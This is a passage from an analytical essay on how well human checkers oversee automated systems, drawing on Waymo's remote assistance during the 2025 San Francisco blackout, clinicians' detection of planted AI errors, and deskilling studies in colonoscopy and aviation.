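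Waymo's staffing figures set an upper limit on the human help an average ride can receive. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, so an average ride can receive no more than about 1.8 minutes of an agent's time. The true figure must be lower, since agents also wait between questions. The cars clearly do nearly all of the driving without human help, but the limit cannot be used to work out how much depends on the few answers that matter.

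One agent for 43 cars is efficient as long as the cars ask for help at different times. Suppose each question takes an agent 30 seconds, so 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. At 100 questions a minute, few cars wait. At 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute, so after ten minutes a new question is behind 600 others and waits more than four minutes. The 30 seconds and the question rates are invented, but any pool of shared checkers has a point beyond which delays grow quickly.

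### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent a request to a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked during smaller outages.

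The first signals failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the number of questions rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to California's transport regulator that it suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to retrieve it after the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

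SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported at least 63 retrievals in its account of a city hearing. That is a small share of the stops, but a single stopped car in a narrow street can block everyone behind it. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

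Waymo's emergency hotline for first responders became overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The hotline was meant to be the fallback when remote assistance had not moved a stuck car, but it failed at the same time as remote assistance because the same event caused a surge in demand for both.

Unlike the shared errors in earlier sections, these shared failures didn't require anyone to give a wrong answer. Waiting for confirmation was cautious, and one car doing so at one broken signal would have done little harm. When hundreds of cars waited, the delay became the main danger. In the cost rule, c, the cost of a check, is fixed, but here it rose with every other car that was asking. A company that sets its rule for requesting help by looking at one car on a normal day will miss this increase.

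Waymo can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. It has also set up an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals, so that staff can respond earlier. Both measures should help in the next power cut, but it is less clear that they would help if every car sent questions about another problem at once, such as roads blocked by rubble. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wants regulators to require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

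The SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the regulator's current rulemaking. The SFMTA has the better argument, because neither a longer record of normal driving nor a test of a single car would have revealed the problem. An exercise could reveal it by sending the remote staff several times their usual number of questions and measuring how long the cars wait and where they stop.

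### Do driverless cars crash less?

In its letter, Waymo reports that over its first 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This figure compares the number of such crashes per mile with a rate for human drivers. Using the same areas matters because a national rate would mix city streets with rural highways.

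A reduction that large is hard to dismiss, but serious crashes are rare enough to leave some uncertainty about the exact figure. If human drivers would have had 30 such crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had three, the result would be compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 71% to 98%, allowing only for chance. Deaths are rarer still. The US averages a little more than one road death per 100 million miles, so 127 million miles would bring only one or two at that rate. That mileage is too small to establish a difference in deaths alone.

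The human rate also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A city deciding whether robotaxis would make its streets safer should include these drivers in the comparison. A sober, attentive driver in a new car with automatic emergency braking would be harder to beat.

The crash figure covers the software and remote agents together, so it can't show how much the agents contribute. It also wouldn't include most of what went wrong on December 20, because a car that stands still and delays an ambulance for 40 minutes has not crashed.

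## Do experts notice when the AI is wrong?

The operator in Tempe missed the danger because she was watching a television show. Most experts who check an AI's work do look at the case, often for minutes, but they still miss many errors. Ordinary records seldom show how many, because a missed error is recorded the same way as a correct answer. Researchers therefore deliberately give experts wrong output and count the corrections to estimate d in the cost rule, the chance that a checker corrects a wrong answer.

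### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience. The last column combines the other two, weighted for the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions.

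| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Copying every AI suggestion would have scored 70%, and only the very experienced readers did that well. They corrected 45.5% of the AI's wrong answers and overturned 17.7% of its right ones. At those rates, their checking reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than 28% of the time. For checking by the inexperienced readers to reduce errors, the AI would have to be wrong more than half the time.

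These figures are too pessimistic to apply directly to a clinic. The readings had no consequences for anyone, and a wrong BI-RADS category is not always a missed cancer, since neighboring categories can lead to the same decision. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so the drop includes both the loss of good advice and the harm from bad advice. But a fall from 80% to 20% is hard to explain unless many readers adopted the wrong suggestion.

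Readers can question a wrong suggestion, but when an AI misses a cancer, they see only an unmarked image. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that readers treat the absence of a prompt as reassurance. The radiologists in the German PRAIM study may have done the same with the "normal" tags.

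Doctors had similar trouble with much older software. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. *Black Box Warning* cites another study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, about a quarter of the time. Some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

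Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. If this result holds, telling doctors to be suspicious of AI addresses only part of the problem, because people who are unsure tend to take advice whatever its source.

### Wrong advice in written cases

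In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), conventional references or both. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

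Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5% for the others, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, flawed advice lowered the share of correct diagnoses on the other three from about 90% to about 62%. That is a large drop, but physicians would still have reached the right diagnosis in most of those cases. Some may never have read the bad advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who consulted it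 was probably larger than the averages suggest.

### An AI that gets steadily worse

The experiments on mammograms and written cases used a fixed AI error rate. A hospital also needs to know whether its doctors would notice if a good system started to malfunction. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants in Germany to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made its recommendations worse across four blocks of ten sounds. In the last block, the display also showed the waveform of a different recording from the one playing, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

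The right-hand column of the table is an illustration, not a result of the study. It shows how often a physician who is right 75% of the time unaided would disagree with the AI.

| Block | AI answers that were right | Expected disagreements in ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 4 or 5 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 7 or 8 |

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI but worse than participants had done without it. The AI was wrong every time in the last block, so participants were right only when they rejected its answer, which means they followed it in about 42% of cases.

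Afterward, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell by about as much, although their unaided accuracy had not declined. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

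In the illustration, the early decline would be hard to notice because a physician would see one or two more disagreements in ten cases between the first and second blocks, and the published procedure has no step where she learns who was right. Missing the decline in the last block is harder to excuse, since she would disagree with the AI most of the time. A hospital would have a much better chance of spotting the decline if it recorded each doctor's answer before showing the AI's and added up the disagreements across many doctors.

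Errors would be easier to detect in some clinics than in the study, and harder in others. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, though experience did not affect the results. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results to consult. But few real systems fail so completely, and a slight decline would be even harder to notice. The last block also combined wrong answers with mismatched images, so the study can't separate their effects.

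### Errors in drafts that clinicians sign

A clinician who reviews an AI-written document has to find errors in fluent text, often without knowing whether there are any. Four studies, described below the table, measured how many errors clinicians find.

| What clinicians reviewed | Kind of error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Draft replies to patients | Errors in the drafts the researchers chose | About 33% |
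| Medical information from GPT-4o | Invented statements | 15.8% |
| Summaries of medical records and conversations | Omissions | 50.4% |
| Emergency discharge documents | Unsupported additions | 82% (18 of 22) |
| Emergency discharge documents | Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 27% (6 of 22) |

In Biro and colleagues' (2025) study of draft replies, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the study had 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area edit 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. At least 13 of the 20 missed each flawed draft, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, so a hospital would not have discovered the problem by asking its doctors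 whether the drafts were good enough.

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that the study with the lowest detection rate involved junior clinicians in simulated encounters. Thirteen percent of them identified none of the invented statements. The group also did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. This weakens the hope that clinicians will take extra care when it matters most, although senior doctors might do better.

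*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial during real care that randomly assigned children leaving an emergency department to ordinary discharge documents or AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts in the analysis. They removed most of the statements that the record didn't support, but left 16 of the 22 abbreviations that the AI had expanded wrongly uncorrected.

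The counts are small, but the difference between 82% and 27% is unlikely to be due to chance. One plausible reason is that a doctor who has just examined a child will notice a finding she never made. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is easier to miss because it replaces something she wrote with a real medical term. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. A detection rate for AI errors therefore means little without the kind of error it covers.

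Human oversight in the trial arguably worked well for one kind of error and badly for another, although Yesil takes the trial as evidence that oversight fails. The reviewers judged that none of the discrepancies left in the final medical records had serious consequences, but with only 58 AI-drafted documents, that result is compatible with a serious error rate as high as 5%.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, studied omissions that an AI had made on its own, which avoids the risk that errors planted by researchers are unrealistic. Three clinicians did 75 reviews of AI-written summaries with the source text available. In about half of the reviews, a program called CARE marked source sentences that seemed important and missing from the summary. Clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without the marks and 60.3% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviews took about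 11 minutes in both cases.

The study's main result is more impressive, with 79.0% of omissions marked when clinicians used CARE, but it counts marks by either the clinician or the program. The published figures imply that about 19% of the omissions were marked by CARE alone. The clinicians may have overlooked these, or seen no point in marking a sentence twice. An automated comparison found that editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without CARE, so the marks did not clearly improve the finished summaries.

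Bedi and colleagues used another AI model to decide what counted as an omission. Two clinicians who checked a sample of short consultations disagreed somewhat about which facts were important enough to include. So a checker's score on omissions partly measures whether she would include the same facts in a summary as the AI grader.

### Weapons in one bag in a hundred

All of these experiments contained far more errors than most clinics would tolerate. The AI was wrong in 30% of the mammogram test cases, and 22% of the draft replies contained an error. Bad advice does much less total harm when it is rare, so the experiments may make the checkers look worse than they are. However, research on searching luggage for weapons suggests that checkers may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

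In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of bags. When half of the images contained a target, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. The volunteers were not professionals, but Wolfe and colleagues later found that newly trained airport screeners also miss targets more often when they are rare.

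People who rarely find what they are searching for stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report it. For baggage screeners, this is sensible with most bags because it saves time and prevents false alarms. The same habit would affect a doctor who signs AI-written notes if one in 100 contains a serious mistake. As the AI improves and errors become rarer, the doctor may catch a smaller share of them. The NTSB described the same problem in people who monitor automated vehicles.

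Clinicians in an experiment may also suspect that some of the advice is wrong, especially if they have taken part in such studies before. Doctors at work don't have that reason for suspicion. For both reasons, the detection rate in a planted-error study could be higher than the rate in practice, even if the study overestimates the total harm.

### Staff who overrode faulty risk scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a telephone hotline decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. A statistical tool gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. Once the tool was in use, a technical fault caused it to calculate some scores from incorrect data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated what the scores should have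 been and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made.

Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even for high-risk reports, where they needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool. They did not know about the fault, so they must have been responding to something else about the case.

This is probably because they had other evidence. They heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history themselves, so a score that was much too high or too low would conflict with what they knew. The participants in the heart-sound study had only the recording and the AI's opinion of it. The difference supports giving checkers a separate source of information and suggests that results from experiments without one may not apply to a doctor who can question the patient.

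This study is also limited because the errors were not randomly assigned. Even a correctly calculated score is only an estimate of the danger to a child, so overriding a wrong score didn't necessarily lead to the right decision. The study shows that staff decisions depended on more than the score on the screen, but it doesn't show that staff caught most of the errors.

### Explanations

Designers often propose that an AI explain its answers so that experts can spot faulty reasoning. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations produced after the prediction. They can change when the input changes slightly, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result. Such an explanation may sound convincing even when the answer is wrong.

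The evidence from users is also discouraging. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. This suggests that explanations should aim to make the answer quicker to check. A highlighted spot on a scan or a quotation from the patient's record can do this because the doctor can judge it for herself, whereas a paragraph of reasoning mainly gives her more reasons to agree. The quotations in the Google DeepMind experiments helped in this way, though the benefit later faded.

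### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Requiring experts to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides the best-known support for this approach. The study tested several such designs, including one that asked for the participant's own answer first, on 199 online participants who chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. Taken together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

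*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. Physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first.

Schlicker and colleagues found that people who classified heart sounds before seeing the AI's recommendation were no more accurate across the experiment than people who saw the recommendation first. The half of participants who classified first could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, while those who saw the recommendation first were right 65% of the time.

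That reversal is uncertain. Each group had only 24 people, and individuals differed widely, so a simple comparison of the last block gives a 95% confidence interval from about 27 points worse to 2 points better for those who judged first. This is good reason to doubt that judging first helped much in that block, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

The studies may disagree partly because their tasks differed. A doctor who disagrees with an AI about a heart sound can only listen again, and if she is still unsure, the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% is a strong reason to defer to it. A person choosing ingredients can think about what is in the food. If so, judging first would help most when the expert can settle a disagreement by examining further evidence. The studies did not test this explanation against others, such as the difference between online volunteers and medical staff.

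Experts who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer give an independent answer, whether or not this improves their final one. In the last three blocks of the heart-sound study, participants' first answers were more accurate than their revised answers. Amoei and colleagues propose sending disagreements straight to a second clinician, which would prevent the first doctor from abandoning a correct diagnosis because of the AI.

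### Training

The trial by Qazi and colleagues shows that a 20-hour course in AI is not enough to make physicians immune to bias from flawed AI advice. Ashoo writes that the training made no difference to this bias, but the trial cannot show that, because all 44 physicians had taken the course and, as Sánchez notes, there was no untrained group for comparison. Without the course, the flawed advice might have lowered their scores by 14 points, or by 25.

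Clinical experience seems to help more reliably. When the suggested mammogram rating was wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still erred on more than half of those images. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also reports a strong protective effect of training level, but the sample was small and the residents read descriptions of images instead of the images themselves. A doctor who can make the diagnosis herself can compare the AI's answer with her own, and a course on language models doesn't teach that ability.

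Practice with feedback has shown some promise in visual search. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of practice with common targets and computer feedback on their answers. The volunteers then missed fewer targets when targets were rare again. Clinicians might do a similar exercise before ordinary review, using a dozen AI-written notes with several known errors. None of the clinical studies described here tested such an exercise.

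### Planted tests

Airports routinely plant errors for screeners to catch. With threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterward that it was a test. This measures how many of the planted weapons screeners catch. It also means they see weapons more often, which may counteract the tendency to stop looking for things that rarely appear.

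*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) proposes that any organization relying on human review seed known errors into the work, measure how often reviewers catch them, and set thresholds at which the AI must defer. This proposal is an opinion and has not been tested, but it addresses a real gap, since a hospital that has never measured how often its reviewers catch errors cannot know whether its checks are worth doing.

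The measured detection rate depends on which errors are planted. A hospital that planted only unsupported additions in discharge documents might conclude that its doctors catch 82% of errors, even though they catch only 27% of wrong abbreviations. The safest errors to plant are ones the AI has actually made, including those that reviewers missed the first time. The hospital should also count how many correct statements the reviewers change, or it will reward people who flag everything.

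Testing doctors with planted errors also requires a large sample. If a doctor catches six of ten, her true detection rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which is too wide a range to judge her individually. Estimating a rate near 60% to within ten points takes about 90 planted errors, so a department would usually have to pool its results. It would also need a reliable way to remove every planted error before the document reaches a patient or another clinician. Unlike the fake gun in an airport screening test, which disappears when the test ends, a fake allergy could stay in a medical record for years.

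### What teams of people and AI achieve on average

Experts can benefit from AI even if they miss most of its errors. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 75% of cases and the AI in 90%. With the AI's help, she is right in 95% of the cases it gets right, but in only 30% of those it gets wrong. Her overall accuracy is then 88.5%, much better than when she works alone but slightly worse than the AI's. To beat the AI, she would have to correct more than 45% of its errors, or change fewer of its right answers to wrong ones.

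*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 74% of unassisted people. But the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Showing people explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference.

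The experiments in that review included many laypeople, but the pattern seems to hold in medicine. Medical Economics quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone, or whichever of the two was better alone.

Experts follow wrong advice from AI, but they also reject correct advice. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on the subject have found that people tend to distrust algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, and this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favor of their first impressions, while accepting wrong ones that fit what they already believe.

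The same doctor may overrule the AI when she feels sure and follow it when she feels unsure, and her confidence may be a poor guide to which of them is right. Urging her to trust the AI less would then raise both d, the share of its wrong answers she rejects, and h, the share of its right answers she rejects. If the AI is accurate, this could easily cause more errors. To raise d without raising h, she needs something that helps her tell right answers from wrong ones, such as a patient she can question or a transcript she can search.

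The comparison with "the better of the two" also sets a demanding standard, because researchers identify the better partner after scoring the answers. A hospital has to choose in advance, and the AI may do worse on its patients than in the published trial. A doctor who adds nothing while the AI works well might still prevent some errors when it fails. In the heart-sound study, participants were right 58% of the time when the AI was always wrong, so they prevented more than half of the errors, though most never noticed that the AI had failed.

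## Does the ability to check survive routine use of AI?

Participants in the heart-sound study could reject the AI's wrong answers because they had already learned to judge heart sounds for themselves. Someone who relies on such a tool for years may lose that ability, and someone who trains with the tool may never acquire it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong.

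An experienced operator controlling a plant by hand can change its output smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring a computer-run plant may be a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet the operator has to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations would not have. Operators get less practice as automation becomes more reliable, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

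The argument applies most directly to work that people stop doing altogether. Radiologists in the MASAI trial still read every mammogram, so they kept practicing, though with the AI's help. Colonoscopy provides the most direct medical evidence on whether that kind of practice preserves the ability to work without AI.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the detection of precancerous adenomas from 40.4% to 54.8%. That trial measured how physicians perform with the software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how physicians who are used to the software perform without it.

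The study covered 19 physicians at four Polish centers who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centers installed AI software that ran on only some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after, leaving out each center's first 100 examinations with the software in place. Physicians found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before installation and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

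The fall was probably in less dangerous growths. Physicians found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and six cancers in the first period and eight in the second.

If AI did cause the fall, the randomized trials may overstate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues point out that physicians in such trials often use AI with some patients and not others, so their unaided results may be worse than before they started using AI. If this effect lowered the unaided rate in the trial of 685 patients by six points, the true gain would be about eight points instead of 14. The gain also varies by setting. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomized trial at centers that already found many adenomas, AI did not significantly increase the share of patients with a detected adenoma.

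### Other explanations for the fall

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop in adenoma detection. The mix of patients may have changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which allowed the centers to take more people from their waiting lists. The physicians may also have been more rushed, since the centers examined 795 patients in the first period and 1,382 in the second. After the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether the patient was 60 or older, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But they didn't know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases or how long physicians had spent inspecting the bowel.

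Results from the days with AI make it more plausible that the patients changed. Physicians using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That is also below the original 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both be low. Lost skill could also lower both rates, but only if the software failed to make up for it.

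Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones, may also have contributed. The center with the highest initial rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while the two with the lowest rates fell by about one and four percentage points. This could explain why the best centers fell most, but it would explain the overall fall only if the first three months had been unusually good for the four centers combined.

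Even if AI caused the fall, the physicians may not have lost any skill. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognize an adenoma. Physicians who expect the software to mark each growth may search less actively, and keep doing so when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. Such a habit might fade soon after the software is removed, whereas lost skill would require retraining.

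Three of the study's authors replied to letters about it, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) under the same title. They called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

### Two studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian physicians performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. One of the researchers had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which physicians found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimeters.

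| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced physicians | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced physicians | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced physicians, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, but its interval (0.53 to 0.89) overlaps it, so both results are compatible with a modest loss.

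Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was temporary, since the Polish physicians were still using AI with other patients and the Norwegians had stopped. The Norwegian study excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimeters, so it could have missed a loss of skill that affected only those polyps. AI hadn't helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced physicians had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

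A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analyzed 4,712 patients at a center that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Physicians there worked both with and without AI, as in Poland, but their detection rate without it did not decline over three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study involved 53 physicians and was not randomized. Physicians could also have improved for other reasons over three years.

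A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that physicians found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI than with it, with invasive cancers found at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may distract physicians with trivial growths. Alternatively, the rooms without AI may have received sicker patients despite the researchers' efforts to match the two groups. Either way, the share of patients in whom a physician finds any adenoma is an incomplete measure of the physician's skill.

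These studies don't establish that AI erodes skill, though many clinicians fear it does. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites an American survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The studies also don't test Bainbridge's concern about the next generation. The Polish physicians were all veterans, the Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, and the Japanese team excluded examinations by novices. An editorial quoted in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (the limbic) warns that trainees could come to rely on the software, which would hide their weaknesses until it was removed.

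### What happens to pilots' skills

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2014 simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues. It found that pilots who rely on cockpit automation retain their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position. This is discouraging for people who check AI, because most of their work is cognitive. A physician, for example, might still handle the colonoscope smoothly but become worse at noticing what it shows.

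In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. Pilots who fly more often may differ in other ways, so the study can't prove that practice caused the better performance, but it gives little reason to assume that a long career preserves a skill a pilot hasn't used recently.

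In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged American airlines to include more manual flying in training and normal operations. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots stay proficient in manual flight and could not easily find out how often they fly manually.

### Rules that require practice

To fly passengers, an American airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. The rule is easy to enforce, but it counts maneuvers instead of measuring ability. If pilots lose cognitive skills before manual ones, three landings may be a poor test of whether they could navigate after the automation fails.

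The rules for nuclear reactor operators are more demanding. To keep an active license, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job. Operators also take an operating test every year and practice responding to specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary.

If Bainbridge is right, the test and the emergency drills matter more than the shifts, because a person can spend 60 hours in a control room without having to diagnose a fault. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

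Some skills may no longer be worth the time it takes to practice them. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Surgeons later learned to handle many of those complications without opening it. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly argue that physicians who leave the search for growths to AI can focus on more useful tasks, such as making sure they have viewed the whole bowel.

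Chehade's example shows that a fallback can become unnecessary when a better one replaces it. But as long as a hospital relies on physicians to catch the AI's misses, those physicians need to be able to find growths without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues accept this, and recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker fallback

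Gan and Gan use an economic model to examine how much unaided skill an organization would choose to keep. In the model, staff look for errors with an automated checker that sometimes stops working. Their unaided skill fades by 15% per period, and practice and training can restore it at a cost. The organization chooses the amount that minimizes its total costs, including the harm from missed errors.

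In the model, detection depends on d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone can tell flawed work from sound work. It has no connection with d in the cost rule. Three sources of evidence add up to its square:

d′² = what an untrained person can detect + staff skill + the checker's contribution

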